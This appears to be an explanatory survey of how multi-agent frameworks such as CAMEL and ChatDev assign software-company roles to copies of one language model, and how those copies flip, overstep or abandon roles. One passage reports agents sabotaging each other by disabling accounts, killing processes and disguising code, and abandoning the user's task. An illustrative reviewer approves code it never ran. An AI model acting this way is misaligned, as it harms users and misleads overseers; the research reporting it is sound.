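# Role adherence and role violations in AI software companies built from one language model

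## How one model is given several jobs, and what counts as leaving one

A multi-agent framework is a program that calls a language model many times, gives each call its own instructions, and passes the resulting text from one call to the next until the work is done. In some of these frameworks, the instructions assign the jobs of a software company. When a user asks for a small game, instances of the same model act as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester to discuss, write and check it. The best-known systems that assign roles this way are CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, all from 2023. Researchers have since found that the instances do not always keep to their roles. For example, a reviewer may rewrite the code, or an assistant may start giving orders. It is less settled whether the roles make the instances differ in any lasting way, or only while the instructions are in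 the model's input.

### One set of weights, two employees

A language model is a function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change when the model is used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as such a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompt, runs the tools and tracks the state of the work. Something outside the model has to track that state because the model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models, for example, is stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation sends the whole of it again with every request.

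Here, a copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share weights and differ only in their input, memory and tools. The role prompt is the part of the input that states which job a copy holds and what the job includes.

Suppose a harness uses two copies of a model, a programmer and a reviewer, to build a game of Snake. The harness sends the programmer a role prompt ("You are a programmer. Write the code the user asks for"), the user's request, and a tool that saves files. The model returns a file. The harness then sends the reviewer a different role prompt ("You are a code reviewer. List the defects in this code and do not change it"), the file, and a tool that can only read. The model reports that the snake can reverse into its own neck. The harness adds this report to the end of the programmer's conversation and calls the model again. The two copies differ only in what the harness sends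 them. If the harness swapped those inputs, the programmer would become the reviewer from the next call on.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a triple (b, p, τ) of base model, system prompt and tool set. They call a workflow homogeneous if every agent in it has the same b, which they say is true of most current frameworks. They prove that a single agent taking on each role prompt in turn yields the same probability distribution over transcripts as the separate agents in such a workflow. The proof requires that the tools behave deterministically, that the choice of the next speaker depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the model picks its words by a fixed rule or with shared randomness. The result follows by a short induction, because both arrangements give the same input to the same function at every step.

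In their experiments, run mainly with GPT-4o-mini, the single agent also matched the multi-agent workflows on coding, mathematics and question answering. The working program differs from the theorem, though, because it keeps one growing conversation. The "reviewer" has therefore read everything the "programmer" wrote, whereas a separate reviewer might see only the file. This seems to have done little harm on these benchmarks, but it could matter more where a checker needs to judge the work without having seen how it was produced.

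### The ways of leaving a role

Role adherence means doing the work the role prompt assigns and leaving other roles' work alone. Role violation is the general term for any departure from that. Researchers also use several narrower terms, which overlap. An invented line from the Snake pair can illustrate each one.

In role flipping, two agents swap roles. For example, the programmer writes to the reviewer, "Add a pause key and send me the code when you have finished," and the reviewer does it.

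Role overstepping is an agent doing work that belongs to another role. For example, a reviewer oversteps if it writes, "The collision check was wrong, so I rewrote the file; please use my version," even if the rewrite fixes the bug. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same example and defines overstepping as output containing behaviour that falls within the responsibilities written in another role's prompt. Overstepping therefore depends on how the other roles' prompts are worded. If no role prompt in the company mentions packaging the game for release, a reviewer that packages it has not overstepped in this sense, even if it has strayed far from its own role.

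Role disobedience is the category "disobey role specification" (FM-1.2) in MAST, a taxonomy of the ways multi-agent systems fail. It means that an agent does not follow its own role prompt. For example, a reviewer told to run the game before approving it writes, "I have not run it, but the code reads well. Approved." The reviewer has not done its job, even though it has not taken over another agent's work. Published definitions of the category differ in breadth, so two counts of "disobedience" may measure different things. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure to keep to the responsibilities and constraints of a role, which covers the reviewer's approval. A checklist in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) has the narrower "acting outside defined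 responsibilities", with the example of an analyst who behaves like a coder. The reviewer's approval hardly qualifies under that wording.

Ignored input (FM-2.5 in MAST) means disregarding another agent's corrections or output. For example, the reviewer has reported the reversing snake, and the programmer replies, "Glad there were no problems. Next I will add the score display." The programmer is still programming, so it has left its role only if the role includes answering the review. It's also possible that the harness cut the review out of the programmer's history, in which case there was no input to ignore. Checking whether the review arrived requires the trace, the full log of one run.

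*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) defines echoing as an agent abandoning its role and mirroring the agent it is talking to. For example, a reviewer echoes the programmer when it writes, "Thanks for looking at my code! I will fix the collision check and send you the new version." This leaves two programmers and no reviewer, whereas after a role flip both jobs are still filled, though by the wrong agents.

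Assigning these labels to thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that labels traces or scores outputs after the fact. A verifier, by contrast, is an agent inside the company whose role is to check another agent's work and accept or reject it. The Snake reviewer is a verifier if the game cannot ship without its approval.

### What a difference between copies can rest on

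Functional divergence means that copies of one model behave differently because they have different jobs. The Snake pair diverges in this way from the first exchange. How long the difference can last depends on whether it comes from the current prompt, stored text, or changed weights.

The current prompt, meaning the role prompt and the list of tools, has measurable effects inside the model. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same subtask with and without a role instruction and compared the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Adding the instruction shifted the activations in a consistent direction. This shift comes from the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not carry over to a call made without the instruction. The instruction may also lose influence while it is still in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues call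 role limits in prompts "soft" and write that they degrade over long exchanges, though they offer this as a premise of their method, not as a finding.

Stored text is whatever the harness saves and later feeds back, such as notes, logs and project files. For example, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a developer using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can give a helper agent a memory directory that lasts from one conversation to the next. The directory is named after the role, and every new copy started as "code-reviewer" receives the opening of the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, as part of its prompt. After some months, such a reviewer might well treat a codebase differently from a copy without the notes, and it might go on doing so after someone reworded its job description. The difference comes from the directory, so deleting the directory would remove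 it, and giving the directory to the programmer would pass it on.

The conversation history is also stored text, and it stays in the model's input only as long as the harness keeps sending it. A copy with forty messages of history as a reviewer may keep acting as a reviewer after its role prompt changes, because those messages are still in its input.

Changed weights are the most durable of the three. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on traces in which no agent overstepped its role, and added a penalty that grew as an agent's output came to resemble other roles' descriptions more than its own. They trained one agent at a time using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. Agents with different corrections are no longer strictly copies, and editing a prompt or a folder can't make them copies again. Such training may become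 more common. The research group Epoch AI argued in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts and that this was unlikely to last. But training would give the agents different weights only if each role had its own separately trained model, not if one model were trained to be a good colleague in every role.

Lasting divergence is functional divergence that persists after the role prompt is removed or changed, or that carries over to new tasks. A role prompt cannot produce it without stored text or changed weights. Experimenters who report it have to say whether they first removed only the role prompt, the role prompt and the conversation, or both of those and the files.

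### Why it matters whether the difference lasts

Departments in human organizations develop their own loyalties and interests because people spend years in them, their careers come to depend on the department's standing, and a new job description does not turn a salesman into an engineer. It is disputed whether departments made up of copies of one model would develop them too.

One reason to doubt that agents will be loyal to their roles is that little distinguishes one agent from another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding (the code around the model) and underlying model, and that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will". In several of the paper's experiments, agents behaved alike where people would have varied. When 30 agents on one model started work on a game together, 18 of them created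 a branch of the code with the same name.

Instances with the same weights can still have different goals, though. The same researchers assigned three instances of one model to the same server software. They told each instance to port the software to a different programming language and did not mention the others. Over four hours, the instances came to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

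Giving each agent a different target language in its prompt was enough to produce this violent functional divergence. The divergence is weak evidence for loyalty, because Anthropic did not test whether the hostility outlasted the instructions, and because in several Mythos 5 runs the agents held a speed contest between the languages and the losers then gave up the task their user had set them.

Oversight depends a good deal on whether roles have lasting effects on the copies. If copies differ only while the prompt makes them differ, a manager can break up a faction by rewriting a few lines, but a reviewer is likely to miss the same errors as the programmer. If the effects last, the reviewer may become more independent, but may also acquire interests to defend.

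### How coding agents assign roles in 2026

Current coding agents mostly use a flatter arrangement than the company frameworks. A lead agent talks to the user and starts subagents for parts of the job; each has its own instructions and conversation and returns its result to the lead. By March 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, found the pattern widely supported. In Claude Code, a subagent is a short text file with a name, a description, and optionally a list of tools and a model. It starts with an empty conversation and, unless the file names another model, Anthropic runs it on the same one as the lead. The sample reviewer can read and search files but has no tool for editing them, so it cannot overstep by rewriting the code, whatever it makes of its instructions. (Switching on its memory also switches on the tools for writing and editing, which rather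 undoes this.)

OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide for its coding agent Codex, also makes its sample reviewer read-only, and it advises developers to write instructions that keep an agent "from drifting into adjacent work". Several of its sample roles run on different models, so they are not copies of one model. The agent team, also in Claude Code, is probably the closest to the older design. Anthropic explains that the team's members share a task list and message one another directly, whereas ChatDev passes the work through a series of conversations between pairs of agents with job titles.

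Roles remain in use. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the upkeep of a codebase, each with its own task, while people set the goals and review the output. But the companies that sell these tools have become wary of job titles for their own sake. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) warns customers against giving every team its own subagent until the system copies the organization chart, and reports that a single agent with loadable instructions frequently did better in comparisons at several firms. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) found that parallel subagents gained about 1 to 5 percentage points on hidden tests, for up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks, which Zhang attributes to extra checking, fresh conversations and more modular code. Anthropic also tried a setup close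 to the older AI companies, with swarms of agents building a fantasy game. One prompt made an agent the chief executive, another prescribed the teams, and a third only told the agents to organize themselves. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all three versions produced bad games.

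## CAMEL and role flipping between two agents

A chat model normally takes its instructions from a person. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology had one copy of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, play a user who gives instructions and another play an assistant who carries them out. The copies sometimes swapped roles, and much of the prompt text is there to prevent this. ChatDev later adopted the same way of writing prompts.

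### Two copies and a task

A person supplies an idea and two job titles. In the paper's running example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, the assistant is a Python programmer, and the user is a stock trader. A third agent makes the idea specific by adding that the bot should read social media for opinions about a stock and trade based on them. The harness then gives the two copies their role prompts, and they begin to talk.

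At each round, the user copy U reads the conversation so far, Mₜ, and writes the next instruction, Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ). The assistant copy A reads both and writes a solution, Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁). The harness adds the instruction and the solution to the conversation and starts the next round. For example, the trader (U) asks for the necessary libraries, and the programmer (A) gives the commands that install them. The trader then asks for the next step, and the rounds continue until the trader declares the task done.

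To produce such conversations in bulk, Li and colleagues had the model generate 50 jobs for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for each pair, which made 25,000 conversations. Some of the pairs were odd, such as an actor who helps an accountant with financial statements. On 100 of the tasks, human judges preferred CAMEL's solution to a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of 453 votes. However, GPT-4 had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into one finished solution, which may explain some of that preference.

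### Four failures and the prompts written against them

Li and colleagues describe four recurring failures, with examples but no counts. Role flipping typically begins when the assistant issues an instruction and the user follows it. In a second failure, the assistant repeats the user's instruction without reversing the roles. In a "flake reply", the assistant promises something, such as a script, but doesn't produce it. Finally, the two copies of the model may thank each other or say goodbye indefinitely. In some of these loops, they remarked that they were stuck and then carried on. The harness keeps calling the copies after a goodbye, and they have to return some text each time.

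The role prompts use the first and second person, as if the partner were speaking, and the user's prompt largely mirrors the assistant's. The table covers the main lines.

| Line in the prompt | Copy that receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a …" | Both | Gives the copy its own job title and its partner's |
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Stops role flipping |
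| "Never flip roles! You will always instruct me." | User | The same ban, seen from the other side |
| Decline honestly what you cannot do, and explain why | Assistant | Stops harmful, false or illegal answers |
| Start with "Solution:" and be specific | Assistant | Stops flake replies and departures from the format |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the user supplying instructions |
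| Instruct "ONLY in the following two ways", with or without an input | User | Puts the conversation in a form suited to training other models |
| "You should instruct me not ask me questions." | User | Keeps the user in command |
| Reply with one fixed word when the task is done | User | Stops endless thanks and goodbyes |

Other lines tell both copies that they share an interest in the task, must never forget it, and should expect instructions one at a time. Li and colleagues don't explain these lines separately or say which line is meant to prevent repeated instructions, although an assistant that must open with "Solution:" has less room to repeat one. They also warn that an assistant's questions can lead to a flip. This makes sense, because a user that answers a question is already doing a little of the assistant's work.

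A prompt can't guarantee that the agents will keep their roles, so the harness also has rules. It ends the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, or if the user goes three rounds without giving one. It also stops at the agreed final word, at the model's limit on text length, or after 40 messages. CAMEL-AI, which maintains the software, still includes "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" in its documentation, with the original explanation, although the model that wording was written for is no longer in use.

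### Counting flips in the conversations

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Minnesota, reports the first rates of role flipping in the CAMEL conversations. In one example, a copy of the model playing an accountant, who is the user, asks an actor to enter some expenses into the accounting software, and the actor promises to do it. The accountant then apologizes, suggests that there was an error in the earlier messages and asks to hear the last instruction again. The actor repeats it. The accountant writes, "Solution: I will enter all the expenses", and the actor answers, "Next request, please."

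The accountant has taken over the actor's work, but the actor has not started giving orders. The accountant's "solution" copies the actor's earlier promise word for word and adds a request for more transactions. Similarly, in the paper's other printed example, a social media manager repeats a zoologist's list of guest speakers as its own solution. Strictly speaking, neither example is an exchange of functions. Both are closer to echoing, because each leaves two assistants and no user.

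Das and colleagues detected flips by looking for the two markers that the prompts require. A user message with "Instruction:" counts as in role, and one with "Solution:" counts as flipped. The rule is reversed for the assistant. A message with both markers counts as in role. A message with neither is an "interruption", which often contains apologies or empty praise.

By this rule, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip. Interruptions were far more common, appearing in 26.12%. Of the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip, which implies a rate of about 1.1% in the rest. Flips were therefore nearly eight times as frequent in conversations with an interruption. In 88.8% of the conversations with both, the first interruption came before the flip. Das and colleagues suggest that confusion over the assistant's replies sets off the flip. The accountant's apology fits this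 well, but the figures also imply that about a third of the flipped conversations had no interruption before the flip. And a conversation with several interruptions would often have one before the flip by chance.

Flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole set. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has more trouble keeping its role as a conversation grows. They may be right, but longer conversations would contain more flips even if the risk per message never changed, because they have more messages in which a flip can happen. A flip could also lengthen a conversation by removing the only copy that is supposed to end it. Comparing the flip rate per message at each position, among conversations that had lasted that long, would settle this.

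Matching strings is easy and repeatable, and it suits CAMEL because the prompts prescribe the format. But it checks only labels, and a copy can change its job while keeping its label. A user that starts doing the work in plain prose counts as an interruption. An assistant that gives the user orders under the heading "Solution:" counts as in role, and so does the actor, who promised several times to fetch or enter records and never produced any. Conversely, a user that quotes the assistant's "Solution:" to criticize it counts as flipped. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 2.94%. That figure comes from gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 with these prompts, so it provides little evidence of how often a 2026 model would flip.

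### The pull of the assistant's position

All the flips that Das and colleagues found were on the user's side. This may be because developers train chat models on conversations in which the model writes the assistant's part, which makes the model less likely to write the user's part, even when a role prompt asks for it. On this view, a copy playing the user tends to slip back into the assistant's role, and the copy playing the assistant doesn't flip because it is already in that role.

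CAMEL supports this theory less firmly than it first appears to. The harness was designed to end a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, so flips by the assistant had less chance to develop or be counted. Li and colleagues, who observed the system before its design was final, describe flips that start with the assistant taking control, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The user's response to such a flip can still fit the theory. In one CAMEL conversation, after the assistant began issuing instructions, the copy playing the user replied that, "as an AI language model", it had no access to the documents. This reply fits because it is a stock assistant's apology, which would be odd coming from a client.

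Changing a model's training gives better evidence. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8b-Base, a model with no assistant training, to write the human's messages in about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. They tested whether this model and several ordinary chat models could stay in the user's role. In each of 2,000 trials, the user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant had said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A model stayed in role if its next message did not pick an answer.

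GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, kept the role in only 38.85% of trials, compared with 80.20% for GPT-4o-mini and 63.25% for Llama3-8b-Instruct, the assistant version of Llama3-8b. The version trained on users' messages kept it in 93.95%. Both Llama versions came from the same base model, so the gap between them is hard to explain without the training. The test covers only a single turn, and Naous and colleagues have no human score for comparison. A real person who knew the answer might well give it when asked, and a small model could pass by ignoring the assistant's request.

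The same experiments may explain CAMEL's endless goodbyes, since assistants seldom end conversations. The models were asked to end a conversation where the real user had ended it, and were scored on a measure that penalizes both stopping too early and going on too long. GPT-4o scored 1.38 out of 100, and the model trained on users scored 63.54. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues from this line of work that choosing a different model would avoid many of the problems that engineers now try to fix in simulated users.

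Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's and assistant's positions inside a model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's to get a direction that separates the two positions. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model write more like a user without being told to, and a judge model's rating rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The direction also pointed modestly away from most of 20 assistant traits, such as being cooperative.

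Jeong and colleagues then followed 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages in which the model played the user. Activation along the user direction fell over the conversation under all four versions of the role prompt. This is roughly the change in activations that should appear if the model is drifting back to the assistant role. They did not count flips, so it remains a guess that a copy with a weaker user signal is more likely to start giving solutions.

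### Other causes of a flip

Distance from the role prompt may matter as much as training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed reason is that as the conversation grows, it takes up more of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the different parts of its input, and leaves less for the prompt. Both explanations could be true, since the prompt's weakening influence would explain when a copy leaves its role, while assistant training would explain how it behaves afterward.

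The harness can also confuse a copy about which messages are its own. Chat models receive a conversation as messages labelled by speaker, usually "user" and "assistant". When two copies talk, each message should be labelled "assistant" for the copy that wrote it and "user" for the other, so they cannot share one labelled history. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) stored the conversation under the speakers' names and relabelled it for each copy as "self" and "partner". They compared this with an ordinary labelled history on 50 invented clients with three conversations each, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With relabelling, the clients' answers to repeated questions about their concerns and feelings drifted less for all three models, and human raters found no echoing in the conversations they checked. The weights had not changed, so a swapped role in a trace is not enough to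 show that training caused it. Luo and Laban tested advice and support conversations and did not rerun CAMEL.

Plain copying may also explain role flipping. Half the messages in a CAMEL conversation open with "Solution:", and in both printed examples from Minnesota the user's flipped message largely copies one that the assistant had already sent. The assistant's habit of repeating instructions looks like the same error in the opposite direction. A general tendency to drift into the assistant's role would not explain that habit, because it would not make the assistant write like a user.

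Das and colleagues also found up to a tenfold difference in flip rates between the occupations given to the user, with 500 conversations for each. Differences in average conversation length did not explain it. All the copies had the same assistant training, so the training alone cannot explain the variation either. Some of it may come from the pairings. An accountant who has to direct an actor through a set of accounts is better qualified to do the work than the actor, and the model may have flipped the roles because that arrangement was more plausible.

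## ChatDev: a software company built from paired conversations

ChatDev joins about ten CAMEL-style conversations, each between an instructor and an assistant, into a software company. The instructor's and assistant's job titles change as the work moves from design to coding and testing. ChatDev's code imports CAMEL's role-playing module. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system, and a revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

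### One request, from idea to tested program

In the paper's running example, a user asks for a basic Gomoku game, in which two players try to get five stones in a row. The harness starts a conversation between a chief executive and a chief product officer. The chief executive asks what kind of product to make, the product officer suggests a desktop application, and they agree. The harness saves the words "desktop application" and closes the conversation. It then starts another conversation, in which the chief executive and a chief technology officer agree to use Python.

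Qian and colleagues call this sequence a chat chain. It follows the waterfall model, an old way of organizing software projects in which each stage finishes before the next begins.

| Conversation | Instructor | Assistant | Text the harness saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product | Chief executive | Chief product officer | "desktop application" |
| Programming language | Chief executive | Chief technology officer | "Python" |
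| First version | Chief technology officer | Programmer | Code files |
| Completing the code | Chief technology officer | Programmer | New code |
| Review | Programmer | Reviewer | One comment with instructions for a fix |
| Changes after review | Reviewer | Programmer | New code |
| Diagnosis of a failed test | Tester | Programmer | Summary of the bug |
| Repair after the test | Tester | Programmer | New code |
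| List of required libraries | Chief technology officer | Programmer | A requirements file |
| User manual | Chief executive | Chief product officer | The manual |

Some of these steps repeat. To complete the code, the harness looks for files with a line that contains only "pass", a Python placeholder, and has the programmer fill the gap. The programmer gets up to five attempts per file. Review and testing also run in loops. An optional art designer supplies images for the game.

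The two design conversations can run for several turns, but by default coding, review and testing each get a single exchange, in which the instructor sends a prewritten message and the harness uses the assistant's reply as the result. This gives much less opportunity for the gradual role flipping seen in CAMEL.

The tester does less than its title suggests. The harness runs the program and puts any error message into the tester's instruction. In the Gomoku example, the program fails because it uses an undefined name, and the tester asks the programmer to find the cause and then fix it.

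If the program runs without an error, ChatDev's code writes "Test Pass!" into the log under the tester's name without calling the tester. If a library is missing, the code installs it and logs that the test engineer found the error and the programmer resolved it, again without calling the model. Anyone counting role violations in these traces should leave such lines out, because no copy of the model wrote them. They may be common, since missing modules made up 45.76% of the bugs that Qian and colleagues found in their 2023 test conversations.

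### The wording of the roles

Three text files totaling less than 28 kilobytes define ChatDev's default company, one each for the roles, the phases and their order. The role prompts all have the same frame: a description of the company, the copy's title, a statement that the two colleagues share an interest in the customer's task, and an instruction to give a response that solves the request. Only the middle part of each prompt describes the job.

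The chief executive is an "active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues". The programmer has "extensive computing and coding experience" in languages such as Python and Java. The reviewer can help programmers assess code, "fix bugs to increase code quality and robustness", and propose improvements. The reviewer's description is one 27-word sentence, shorter than the frame around it.

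ChatDev's role descriptions list what each role can do but not what it must leave to other roles. The reviewer's prompt mentions fixing bugs, and the programmer's covers writing software in general, so the two jobs overlap. A reviewer that rewrites a file is therefore not necessarily overstepping. Later researchers who measured overstepping in ChatDev had to draw some of these boundaries themselves.

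The phase prompt adds a more specific task. In a review, for example, the task is to give the single highest-priority comment and instructions for fixing the problem. A copy with the same role prompt would behave quite differently if the task in its phase prompt were to write the user manual.

### Who may end a discussion

The phase prompt for choosing the type of product includes the rule that once both colleagues have given their opinions and agree, "any of us must actively terminate the discussion" by replying with a fixed marker and the decision. The marker is the word INFO in angle brackets in the released code, END in the 2023 paper and SOLUTION in the 2024 version.

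The rule gives the chief executive no special authority, so a product officer that writes the marker after both have agreed is following the prompt. Later studies count some endings by a junior agent as role violations. An ending by the product officer may break the rule if it comes before the executive has answered, but not simply because the product officer is junior.

ChatDev's code looks for the marker in the assistant's message first and then in the instructor's, and ends the conversation when it finds one, without checking whether the two agents agree. In a conversation about the type of product, this gives the product officer the first chance to end it. A business might want the chief executive to have the last word. The original ChatDev did not work that way, though the Berkeley team behind MAST later tested a change of this kind.

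Sometimes the two copies agree but omit the marker, or keep thanking each other as in CAMEL. After ten turns at most, the harness starts a one-turn conversation between a chief executive and a counselor. The counselor passes on the whole discussion and asks the executive what the discussion concluded. Qian and colleagues call this self-reflection, although the executive is a new copy that took no part in the discussion it is summarizing. Self-reflection happened an average of 1.24 times per project in their 2023 trial.

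### Two kinds of memory

Short-term memory is the list of messages in the current conversation, as in CAMEL. Long-term memory is the set of results from earlier conversations. If Sₖ is the result of conversation k, and Pₖ₊₁ is the next phase prompt with blanks for earlier results, the next conversation opens with Pₖ₊₁(S₁, …, Sₖ). Most prompts use only some of these results.

This keeps the prompts short, which was important for the models of 2023. In the first trial, half of the programs that failed to run failed because the code exceeded the model's limit on text length. The harness also shows the copies only the latest version of the code.

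The drawback is that each agent lasts for only one conversation. ChatDev creates a new pair of agents for every phase, so the programmer that writes the game shares no messages with the one that asks for a review or the one that makes the changes, and those two share none with each other. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which Qian co-wrote, describes an agent's role as something that "may change depending on the phase". The job title is therefore best understood as a position in the process, which a new agent fills each time.

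The programmer that makes the changes receives the task, the type of product, the programming language, the current code and the reviewer's comment, but not the discussion behind any of them. Suppose the first programmer had chosen a small board because the technology officer wanted the game to fit on a phone. The later programmer would see the small board but not the reason for it, and might enlarge it.

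The reviewer keeps even less of the earlier exchange. In a second round of review, the harness sends it the new code and the design decisions but not its earlier comment, so the reviewer can't tell whether the programmer followed its advice and may repeat the same point. A person can also take over as reviewer, and the harness then puts what they type where the model's comment would go in the programmer's prompt.

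These fresh starts make it hard for a copy to develop loyalty to its role. One copy's behavior can still affect later copies through the code, since a cautious reviewer may leave more error checks in the game than a careless one. But every later copy receives that code, whatever its title, so the code doesn't make the next reviewer more cautious than the next programmer.

The team later added Experiential Co-Learning, a method that gives agents memory lasting from one project to the next. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026), the project's own page, dates the method to December 2023. The agents collect shortcuts from past projects and use them on new tasks. Such stored text could produce lasting divergence. But OpenBMB describes the shortcuts as belonging to "instructor and assistant agents", so the memory seems to be divided more by the two sides of a conversation than by job title.

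### Asking before answering

Language models often fill gaps in an instruction with guesses. If the reviewer tells the programmer to add a missing library but doesn't name it, the programmer may invent one. Qian and colleagues call such errors coding hallucinations, a term they also use for unfinished functions and undiscovered bugs.

ChatDev's remedy is "communicative dehallucination". The instructor gives an instruction as usual, but the assistant asks for a detail it needs, such as the exact name of a library. The instructor supplies it, and they may repeat this several times before the assistant gives its formal answer. While the assistant asks questions, it directs the conversation, so the two briefly swap roles.

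CAMEL's prompts try to keep the assistant from asking questions, because a question can start a role flip. ChatDev deliberately swaps the roles and then restores them, so a detector that only looked for assistants giving instructions would count some of ChatDev's normal work as failure. The 2023 ChatDev paper called an earlier form of this method "thought instruction" and described it as a "role flip".

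In the review step, the programmer and the reviewer swap the instructor role between two conversations. In the first, the programmer asks the reviewer what is wrong with the code. In the Gomoku example, the reviewer answers that two functions are unfinished, one that checks for a winner and one that checks for a full board. In the second, the reviewer tells the programmer to make the changes. The harness decides who instructs in each conversation, so the swap doesn't depend on either copy of the model.

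### Measuring the programs

Qian and colleagues first tried ChatDev on 70 tasks from CAMEL's collection, using a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. On average, a project took about seven minutes, cost $0.30 and produced about 132 lines of code. They report that 86.66% of the programs ran. No whole number out of 70 gives that percentage, so the figure probably comes from a smaller sample.

For the 2024 version, the researchers used the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), which has 1,200 short descriptions of programs in 40 categories. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, using categories from four app stores, and then checked them against the researchers' rules. These rules excluded, for example, programs that need the internet or several players, which makes the tasks easier to evaluate but also simpler than much real software. Because ChatDev also ran on a ChatGPT model, the dataset may favour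 requests that suit it.

The evaluation has four measures:

- Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code.
- Executability is the share of programs that compile and run.
- Consistency is the similarity between the request and the code, after a model has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- Quality is the product of the other three.

ChatDev scored 0.56 for completeness, 0.88 for executability and 0.8021 for consistency. Its quality score is the product of the three, 0.3953. None of these measures tests whether the program does what the user asked or whether the agents kept to their roles. A Gomoku game that declares the wrong winner could pass the first two measures and still score well on consistency, because its code mentions boards, stones and players.

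### Removing the roles

Qian and colleagues then removed the roles from all the agents' system prompts and ran the company again, still on GPT-3.5. Quality fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest loss from any part they removed, and executability fell from 0.88 to 0.58. Because quality is a product that includes executability, the drop in executability alone would have reduced it by about 34%, compared with the total reduction of 44%.

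The ChatDev paper explains the result with two examples from the conversations. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built programs that had them, while a programmer without a role tended to write command-line programs. A reviewer told to look carefully for bugs was more likely to find them, while a reviewer without a role made comments too general for the programmer to act on.

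Both examples fit specialization, in the sense that copies with different prompts did different work. They also fit the simpler explanation that more specific instructions lead to better output. "Prefer graphical interfaces" is a request about the product and would probably work just as well without a job title. ChatDev's released code puts such a request in the prompt for the coding phase, and a setting turns it on or off.

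The example about interfaces also doesn't explain the largest change well. A command-line program usually needs fewer libraries than one with windows and buttons, so it should be easier to run, yet fewer programs ran without the roles. Vague reviews are a better explanation, since they would leave more errors in the code. But the reviewer may have improved because of the words "careful" and "bug detection" rather than because it was given the role of reviewer.

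The ablation can't separate these possibilities because it removes the title and the job description together. A better experiment would also test titles without descriptions and descriptions without titles. It could then swap the titles, so that a copy called "programmer" received the reviewer's description. If the programs stayed as good, the effect would come from the descriptions. If they got worse, the title would matter too, perhaps because it brings in knowledge about the job that the description leaves out.

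Without roles, ChatDev still scored higher than MetaGPT (0.1523) and the single-agent GPT-Engineer (0.1419) did with their usual prompts. The systems differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chat chain is responsible for a good part of ChatDev's performance. The ablation left the chain in place, so the copies were still prompted to write, review and repair code in turn.

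The ablation also provides little evidence about whether roles last. The copies in the second company never had roles, so the ablation could not show whether a reviewer would keep reviewing after losing its role prompt.

Newer models may need this kind of help less. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev. With ChatGPT, a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester solved 68.2% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with 52.2% for a single agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team solved 80.8% and the single agent 79.6%, so the advantage shrank from 16 points to 1.2. Sometimes the analyst and tester raised so many unlikely situations that the coder got the main task wrong. These figures are not for ChatDev, and they measure the whole team rather than the role prompts, but they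 are a reason not to assume that removing the roles would do as much damage with a model from 2026.

### From company to platform

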